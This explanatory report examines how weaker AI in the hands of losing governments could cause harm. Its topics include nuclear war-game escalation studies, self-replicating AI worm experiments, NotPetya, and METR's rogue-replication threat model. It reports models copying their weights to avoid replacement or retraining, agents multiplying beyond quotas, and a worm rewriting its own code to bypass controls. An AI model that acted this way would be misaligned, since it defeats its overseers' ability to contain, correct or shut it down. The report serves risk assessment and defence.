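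These were accidents, not misalignment. Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles, and it had no learned goal that could differ from the Army's. The accidents therefore provide no evidence about how often an AI would knowingly misuse a weapon. They do show that a system with very little intelligence can contribute to unintended deaths if it has access to weapons and people have little time to check it. A misaligned system connected to the same launchers could do at least as much damage.

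In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15 fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait, and early reports disagreed about whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti jet was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) put the cost at nearly $250 million. Economically, that is far too small to count as bounded loss of control, which starts at about $1.4 billion, more than five times as much.

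### Do weaker models escalate more in war games?

Language models can do much more than classify radar tracks, and a desperate government might ask one for strategic advice. Researchers have studied what models might recommend by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran games with eight fictional countries, all played by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They also calculated an escalation score, in which a peaceful gesture counted as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60. These are the results for the scenario that began without a conflict:

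| Model | Nuclear attacks, as a share of all actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4 and escalated about twice as much. But GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 that wasn't trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched far more nuclear attacks than GPT-3.5. It once justified an attack partly with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base could read less text at once and so saw less of the game's history. Still, the results suggest that a model's training can matter more than its capability. A desperate side that strips out a model's safety training to make it more obedient could therefore make it more likely to escalate.

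In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games.

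The most relevant result for a losing side is that GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games that would end on a known turn, it used them every time and won 75%. The only three all-out wars happened in games with deadlines, when a model faced defeat or a threat to its survival. This looks much like gambling for resurrection. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never made any.

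Two of the three all-out wars were accidental. In Payne's game, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets in another, and an accident turned each into all-out war. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. It also points out that the game favoured aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory.

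The largest of the three studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of long games. It put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, asking each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of their answers, but to use it in less than 2%.

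The lowest rate came from ERNIE 4.5 and the highest from GLM-4.7. Both are open-weight models, so a government choosing a model to download might get either extreme. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne ranked the models by capability. Only the 2024 results suggest that weaker models escalate more, and those results are mixed.

### How well do the games predict real decisions?

A model's tendency to escalate in these games isn't necessarily misalignment. The model plays the leader, so it isn't disobeying anyone when it launches a nuclear attack, and a real government might want an adviser that aggressive.

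Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If this explanation is correct, a model advising a real government might also escalate, because it would have learned from the same texts.

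Results also depend heavily on how a test is designed. Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games, it went from rarely using tactical nuclear weapons to always using them when there was a deadline. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike, which increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase for any model was 8.3 points, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. The studies measured different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a forecast.

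Multiple-choice questions may also make models look more aggressive than they would be as advisers. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options in a small sample of questions, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Many of the alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

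The models' inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use. For 24% of the questions about escalation, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once. A leader who had already decided to gamble could keep asking until the model agreed, while a careful staff would ask repeatedly to see how much the advice varied.

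### Who else would have to agree?

An AI's bad advice or mistaken warning does no damage unless somebody acts on it. Leaders who fear losing power have a strong reason to keep control of their most powerful weapons, since whoever controls those weapons could threaten them too. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders facing defeat might break that promise, but self-interest would probably still lead them to keep control of the weapons.

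However, a leader can keep the authority to decide and still lose much of their control. Hawley notes that the US military has long required "positive human control" of its automated weapons without clearly defining it, and that in practice a person sitting at the controls could be enough to meet the requirement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had a minute to decide and nearly all their information came from Patriot. A president who alone can order a launch but learns about incoming missiles only from an AI would be in a similar position.

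Separate locks on weapons are another safeguard. A nuclear weapon may need a code that only a few people have and that a weak AI can't guess. The standby setting on the Patriot launchers was a much simpler lock, and it worked until an officer released it without realising what would happen next. Locks can stop an AI from firing by itself, but they don't help if people open them because of a false warning.

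Adding people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. The Washington Post (2004) reported the military's finding that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. If each of three teams independently misreads one track in 100, all three will misread the same track only once in a million. If they all rely on the same faulty data, the chance could be close to one in 100. A desperate government that uses one AI model to process its radar data, brief its generals and advise its president might appear to have three independent checks but really have only one.

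The most effective safeguard in 2003 was to stop using the automation. After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because there often isn't time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The coalition could take that risk because it was winning. A government whose capital is attacked with missiles every night might leave the automatic mode on and accept that it will sometimes shoot down its own aircraft.

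Most losing sides have no weapons of mass destruction, which is more reassuring. An armed group's few hundred drones can't destroy humanity, however badly its AI behaves. The drones could still do great harm by breaching a large dam or attacking a neighbouring state that then joins the war. So for nearly every desperate actor, giving weapons to a weak AI creates a real risk of bounded loss of control but very little direct risk of the strict kind.

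### A losing nuclear power

The exception is a nuclear-armed state that is losing a war. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. But neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan could have invaded the country it defeated, so those cases are weak evidence of what a nuclear-armed government would do if it expected to be overthrown. The states Goemans considers likely to gamble include Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

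An AI adviser might make this worse. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, but only 10% of the time when they advised the United States in the same situations. The difference isn't necessarily a flaw, because countries have different nuclear strategies. But testing a model as an adviser to the United States could make it look more cautious than it would be as an adviser to a weaker nuclear state. The threats might also fail. In Payne's games, the other side backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

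A rough calculation shows how a weak AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without being able to take over the world. Suppose a losing nuclear government gives an AI a direct role in launching its weapons, and the AI has a 1 in 10 chance of being misaligned, as in the earlier examples. If a misaligned AI has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a launch that the government doesn't want, and such a launch has a 1 in 10 chance of growing into a war from which humanity never recovers, the total risk is

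0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

That equals the earlier illustrative risk of takeover from a careful user of frontier AI, and is 20 times the risk from a reckless user of weak AI. The argument from inability doesn't apply here because the government has supplied the destructive power.

The result depends heavily on the last two numbers. If officers keep the launch codes and check every warning against a separate radar, the chance of an unwanted launch might fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which would make the total 1 in a million. The total would also be 1 in a million if the AI kept its direct role but the state had so few warheads that an unwanted launch had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

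This calculation leaves out misuse, such as an attack the leader orders with the AI's help, and accidents, such as the AI mistaking something harmless for an incoming missile. Either could be more likely than a launch caused by misalignment.

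## Can AI below the frontier copy itself and spread?

An AI that can copy itself onto other people's computers could gain resources its operator never had, unlike an army's AI, which can launch only the missiles the army has. Autonomous replication means that an AI installs working copies of itself on other machines without human help. If the copies then do the same, the AI is acting as a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human action.

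A language model can't normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but an agent that can run commands can copy the file that holds them. To spread, the agent must find another computer, get into it, copy the weights and supporting software across, and start the model there. The main experiments so far have each made at least one of these steps easier than it would be in a real attack.

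### Copying without breaking in

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had models make working copies of themselves in another file system, without having to break into it. This took about 30 steps, mostly routine ones such as writing code and typing commands, and the researchers ran few trials. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 follow-up, in which Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, copied itself to another machine 70% of the time when it had direct access to that machine.

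UK AISI set harder tests in 2025, which a model could fail even if it passed the Fudan test. It divided replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power, setting up a model on a new machine and keeping access to that machine. The seven frontier models it tested were good at dealing with cloud providers but struggled to install copies and keep their access. None could yet do everything replication requires.

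Anthropic and OpenAI once treated replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has since dropped it from the abilities that trigger stricter security, and OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it. A model's release is therefore no evidence that it can't replicate.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. They set up two simulated machines, one running an agent and the other running a website with a planted security flaw. They told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new model answered a request.

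The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage. It leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open) | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 58% | 56% | 33% |
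| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The main obstacle for the Claude models was producing a working copy after breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 produced one in 29 of 36. Skill at hacking is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can replicate, and models can quickly gain the skill they lack.

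The most important result for a desperate side is that Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of its runs. It ran on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a closed model released in March 2026, also succeeded 33% of the time. With only 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%, so the two models may not be exactly equal, but the small open model can clearly do the task.

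If refused runs count as failures, the success rate falls to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A government can train the refusals out of an open model it has downloaded, so the higher figures are more relevant to the open models it might use.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how often it spread another model, not itself. Opus 4.6 is a closed model and had no access to its own weights, so it installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If the new copy had then attacked a similar machine, its chance of success would have been about 19%.

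Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a computer in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

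One successful chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. In repeated tests against three targets, each with a different flaw, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19% of the time on the first, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each, the chance of getting through all three would be about 1 in 1,000. But a worm can try again. At 6% per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate if nobody reacts to the failures.

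The targets were easy. Each website had one simple flaw and gave away login details that real websites rarely expose. The targets had no firewall or monitoring, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. The machines also had powerful chips, which most computers on the internet lack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

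Outside experts told Live Science it was too soon to panic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). One of them, Casanova-Mazet, thought the real news was how fast the success rates had risen.

### A worm that ran for a week

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a more ambitious test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small devices, each with at least one common security weakness. They then released an AI worm on one machine and let it run unattended for seven days. The worm started with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It ran on an unmodified open model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip.

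Across 15 runs of this experiment, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It reached five generations on average, counting the original worm's copies as the first generation and the copies they made as the second.

Most attempts failed, as the totals for all 15 runs show.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
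|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Correctly identified its weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Took full control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a copy of the worm | 306 | 88% |

Only about a third of the attempts produced a copy. The model usually chose a suitable attack, but the code it wrote often contained errors. The worm succeeded because other copies kept returning to the same machines with new approaches. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network.

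Earlier researchers had dismissed models this small as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues attribute their result to the software around the model. It divided an attack into phases, recorded what the agent had discovered, and stopped it from repeating failed ideas. It also supplied ready-made tools for installing the worm, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this alone. The 88% success rate in the last stage therefore partly reflects the researchers' work. A government would need skilled people to build similar software, but once it was built, the model would not have to be very good.

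An old model can also use new information. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When the researchers supplied published descriptions of these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A desperate side could keep an ageing model useful by supplying it with descriptions of new flaws.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody was monitoring or defending the network. Every machine also had a known type of flaw and could connect directly to all the others. On a real network, the worm would have to search for weak machines among well-protected ones, and its many failed attempts might expose it. However, the researchers deliberately left out any features that would help the worm hide, and a real attacker would probably add them.

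Another limitation is that the copies in the main experiment used models running on shared chips that the researchers provided, rather than running their own. In a separate test on machines with real chips, the worm installed both itself and a working model in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm doesn't need a powerful chip in every machine, because copies on weaker devices can use the model on a stronger one.

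Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that experts disagreed about how worrying this was, and that some saw no cause for panic.

### From data centres to television boxes

If an AI can run only on data-centre chips, it can spread to few machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, investigates whether AI could run on cheap household devices instead.

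Researchers first split Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the test showed only that the hardware could run it.

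It ran at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. If taking over one device required 300 answers of 500 tokens each, just generating them would take about four and a half days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double.

They also calculated how much computing power a very large outbreak would provide. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, included more than two million at its peak. With 15 devices running each copy, two million could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the copies would produce about as much text as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. An AI belonging to a government with no chips would gain a lot from this, but one trying to overpower the rest of humanity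 would still have very little computing power.

A second test was whether a small model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters, got Llama 3.1-8B running on eight of nine kinds of device. This step would be hard for a conventional worm, because its authors have to anticipate each kind of device.

Notes from earlier copies also helped. When Qwen3.5-9B stopped producing new approaches, the researchers started a new copy and gave it the notes and error messages left by previous copies. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no further training. Letting the model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, didn't help, because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions.

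The closest thing to a full test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. With GLM-5.2, Z.ai's large open model, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence.

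Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think small models that can spread their own weights might follow soon afterwards. That would be less than a year after GLM-5.2's release in June. However, a model that can do every step separately may take longer than expected to combine them.

### Was Anthropic's test too easy?

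Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, thought the experiment didn't support Anthropic's headline. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the target devices required no password, that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread.

The objection about passwords is a good one. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that the researchers removed some security steps. The trials therefore provide no evidence that GLM-5.2 can break into a protected device and then spread from it. Other research partly fills this gap. Small Qwen models broke into machines in Palisade's experiment, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, can build working attacks by itself. But success at separate steps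 in different experiments doesn't show that a model can complete the whole sequence, because the smaller models failed at joining the steps.

The objection about launching software is less damaging, because a real worm also needs software around its model, and its author would write that software in advance. The result still depends on a skilled human builder, as it did for Guan and colleagues.

GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1-8B, a far smaller model, on the devices rather than its own weights. If the attacker lost access to GLM-5.2, the worm would have to continue with the models it had installed, and models of that size can't yet complete the whole process reliably. Depending on a large model running elsewhere also gives the worm a weak point that defenders can attack.

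Newer research hasn't settled whether the forecast is right. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, from November 2026, mostly uses tiny models of 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. It tests whether such a model can write a program that trains its own successor, which is a different problem from spreading across a network.

Kurtzer's last objection, that the researchers told the AI to spread, is a strong reply to the fear that an ordinary assistant will suddenly escape. But it does not apply if the operator is a losing government that wants a worm, since the government would give the AI the same order.

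### Would an AI copy itself without being told?

The worm experiments tested whether models can replicate when ordered to, not whether they would do so without an order. Evidence on the second question comes from other tests, most of them on models that were at or near the frontier at the time.

*Frontier Models Are Capable of in-Context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. In another 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights out of the developer's control in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Claude 3 Opus is far behind today's frontier, so a model doesn't have to be very capable by current standards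 to behave this way.

These results come from situations that gave the model a particular reason to escape. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even though the success rate when models were trying rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motive to replicate.

A model might also replicate because copying itself helps with an ordinary job. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents in realistic workplaces, where they had legitimate tasks and access to a system for running programs on a group of machines. Over half of the models tried to replicate under pressure from their work.

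That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers define replication broadly enough to include an agent that starts extra copies of itself to meet an operational goal. Running more copies is a normal remedy when an online service is overloaded. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that an agent doing this could take computing power away from other critical services, especially if it disregards quotas or instructions not to multiply. For example, if a besieged government had only one working data centre, an AI that copied itself to keep the tax office online could leave too little computing power for the hospital records system.

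ROME's unprompted cryptocurrency mining showed a related tendency to acquire computing power, but ROME didn't copy itself.

Unprompted replication therefore seems possible but uncommon, and seems to depend heavily on the situation. None of these studies shows whether weaker models are less prone to it than stronger ones. Training could make it more common, because developers increasingly train agents to work on long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Air and colleagues point to older arguments that such training will produce a drive for self-preservation, though this remains a prediction.

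### How an order to spread can go too far

A desperate side in a war can order its AI to replicate, whether or not the AI would do so unprompted. If a government orders a worm to spread through enemy railway computers and it does, the harm is misuse, because the government wanted it. But the government will also want the worm to stay out of its own hospitals, leave neutral countries alone and stop when the war ends. An AI that the government doesn't trust may follow the order to spread but not these limits.

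Programs with no intelligence have already done more harm than their creators intended. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about 10% of the computers on the early internet within a day and accidentally disabled them, or effectively did. An AI worm could also cause harm by accident, for example by mistaking a neutral country's railway for the enemy's. But it could instead show misalignment by knowingly attacking the neutral railway because more copies of itself would help it reach its target.

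Guan and colleagues saw a milder form of this. They hadn't told their worm to change its own code, but it did so several times to get past security controls on the machines. They therefore relied on barriers in the software that ran the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't reach them, rather than on limits inside the worm. A government that releases a worm onto enemy computers has no such outer barrier. It can write "stay inside this country" into the worm's code, but the worm may be able to edit that code.

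A worm can also lose its restrictions by mistake. In the Palisade chain, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next. If a worm passed on shortened notes instead, later copies might keep the goal but lose the restrictions, as the agents did in Ying and colleagues' simulated workplaces.

Once a few copies have lost a limit, they may eventually outnumber the rest. Suppose 99 copies out of 100 obey a rule to attack only military computers, and their number doubles each generation. The other copy has lost the rule, and its descendants triple each generation because they have more targets. After 12 generations, there are about 406,000 obedient copies and 531,000 disobedient ones. Guan and colleagues' worm averaged about five generations in a week, so 12 generations would take two to three weeks at that pace.

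This is natural selection, which requires differences that copies can inherit but doesn't require any copy to want to escape. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that copying weights exactly produces no evolution, because every copy is the same. But a worm's notes, instructions and supporting code can change even if its weights don't. In Anthropic's tests, inherited notes made later copies more successful. A worm could pass on a bad habit in the same way.

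Ordering a worm to survive and multiply makes it harder to call back, because avoiding shutdown becomes part of its job, while for most AI systems it is at most a means to some other end. If the worm's operator signs a ceasefire and sends a message telling it to stop, a copy might treat the message as an enemy trick, or never receive it because it has lost contact. If the government has fallen, there may be nobody left to send the message.

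A more capable model might understand the limits better but also be better at getting round them, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger. They do show that spreading through poorly defended machines takes far less ability than taking over the world. None of these worms had to survive people's attempts to remove it, so the experiments don't demonstrate rogue replication in METR's sense.

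## How much harm could a spreading weak AI do, and could it be stopped?

Computer worms were causing billions of dollars of damage before AI could write or steer them. Governments released WannaCry and NotPetya, probably the two costliest, in 2017. NotPetya is more like an AI that a desperate side might release, because Russia used it against an enemy in a war and could not confine it.

### A weapon that left the war

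In June 2017, three years into the fighting between Russia and Ukraine over eastern Ukraine, Russian intelligence officers sent out the NotPetya malware as an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. They had broken into the program's servers. According to the trade site Smarter MSP, NotPetya then spread using EternalBlue, an attack tool that hackers had leaked from the US National Security Agency, to take over Windows computers that lacked a recent security fix. It also used a tool called Mimikatz to collect passwords from a computer's memory, which let it log in to machines that had the fix. NotPetya then scrambled each computer's disk and demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because nobody could unscramble the files.

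A researcher at Cisco called it the fastest-spreading malicious software the company had seen, according to InsideHook. A Ukrainian official claimed it wiped 10% of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery.

NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine, using EternalBlue only to spread it within a network. But companies' networks cross borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. It also disabled an American hospital network and damaged companies in Russia itself.

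Maersk recovered partly by luck. It needed a copy of its domain controller, the server that records who may use a network, and the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had protected it. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) reports that sending the data to Britain over the office's slow connection would have taken days. Nobody in the office had a British visa, so one employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to London.

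In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over this and other attacks. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) puts the losses to three of the victims at nearly $1 billion. The total was probably about $10 billion, according to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI. Their estimate relies mainly on a study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among businesses that depended on them. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim, gives $2.6 billion.

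The 2017 worm NotPetya had no learned goals, so it couldn't be misaligned. Russia intended the damage in Ukraine, but much of the damage elsewhere may have been accidental. Russia was also in no danger of defeat at the time, which gave it some reason to hold back. A government that expected to fall might not bother to limit its worm.

WannaCry, which appeared the month before, used the same leaked tool. North Korea released it, apparently to raise money through ransoms. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. But WannaCry checked whether a nonsensical web address existed, and stopped scrambling files if it did. A security researcher noticed this and registered the address for a small fee, which ended most of the attack. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, with low confidence.

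NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is about seven times the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. The lower estimate for WannaCry is just below that threshold. A program with no intelligence can therefore do enough damage to reach the bounded level, at least when it carries an exploit as good as EternalBlue.

### How bad could a worm be?

Small changes could have made both worms much worse. WannaCry's makers could have left out the web address, and NotPetya's makers could have let it use EternalBlue to spread between networks. Halstead and Righetti use several methods to estimate the damage from such worst-case versions.

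| Assumption | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|
| The worm destroys 5% of the world's computers, which cost $500 each to replace | $25 billion |
| It infects between 250,000 and 613,000 companies, as in scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |
| It costs the world 0.5% of its output, the share that Ukraine's finance minister said NotPetya cost Ukraine | $408 billion |
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |

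The highest figures are implausible because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, and people disconnect computers once they know about it. Damage also rises more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. Halstead and Righetti estimate roughly $100 billion for 2017. For a worm released today, they use $10 billion to $150 billion, since better security software would make it harder for the worm to spread.

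A loss of $100 billion would be about 70 times the lower limit of the bounded range, but only 1/5,500 of the $550 trillion at the top of Stix and colleagues' scale. The estimate covers only economic costs, not the deaths a worm might cause by shutting down hospitals or any war it might start.

### What would AI add?

The hardest part of making such a worm is the attack tool, or exploit. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works on more than ten million machines, gives an attacker extensive remote control and doesn't require the victim to click on anything. WannaCry used a leaked exploit, EternalBlue, and appeared within about a month of the leak, which suggests that the rest of the work is much easier. Halstead and Righetti think the strongest states can almost certainly build both the exploit and the worm. They give North Korea or Iran a 5% to 60% chance, leading criminal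 groups at most 5%, and individual hackers roughly zero.

Their model multiplies three numbers for each class of attacker: the chance that it is capable of an attack, the chance that it is willing, and the damage. If pᵢ is capability times willingness for class i, then the expected damage from the first attack in a year is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage

AI makes armed groups more capable of releasing a destructive worm, and desperation can make them more willing to do it. Suppose one faction has a 2% chance of being capable and a 10% chance of being willing, and that the worm would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is then 0.02 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. If an open model raises the chance that the faction is capable to 50%, the expected damage rises to $500 million a year. If the faction also starts to lose its war, and the chance that it is willing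 rises to 40%, the expected damage reaches $2 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti give reasons to expect that second change. States normally avoid destructive worms because other countries may retaliate, the worm may spread back to harm them or their allies, and their hackers could be doing something more useful, such as spying. An active conflict can weaken these reasons, and governments that care little about diplomatic consequences are less restrained even in peacetime.

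With the Forecasting Research Institute, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments, about a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit within three months. By default, the model in the scenario had no safeguards and anyone could download it, much like the AI a desperate side might use. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as it was if AI made no further progress. Median expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Actual damage has averaged around $1 billion a year since 2009.

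These are rough guesses. The first round of the survey had 21 respondents and the second had 17, only four of them experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited the experts because they were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. The respondents couldn't discuss their answers, and nobody can score their forecasts if the scenario doesn't happen.

The survey also began before Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at building exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late, and can't easily rule out that a Mythos-level open model without safeguards would already reach that level.

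A desperate side might gain little from this destruction. Sulmeyer (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less strategic effect than people expected. Sulmeyer thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will ease. But even with poor odds, a leader facing defeat might still gamble on an attack, and it could harm other countries whether or not it helped the attacker.

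The GovAI estimates exclude worms that can change their own code after release, so they don't cover a worm steered by AI, like the one Guan and colleagues tested. Such a worm could keep spreading after a security fix that would have stopped WannaCry. But it would probably spread much more slowly, giving defenders more time.

### How a rogue population could grow

METR's 2024 threat model for rogue replication has four parts:

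1. Getting loose. An agent that runs on a closed model must first copy the weights out of the company that holds them. An agent that runs on an open model can skip this step, because the weights are already public.
2. Acquiring resources. The agent needs computers to run on, so it must hijack them or find money to rent them.
3. Evading shutdown. It has to hide, or have copies in enough places that nobody can remove them all.
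4. Growing in number. The copies must gain new computers faster than they lose old ones.

A desperate government could help with the first two parts by deliberately releasing the agent and giving it money. It could help much less with the last two, which depend on what everyone else does.

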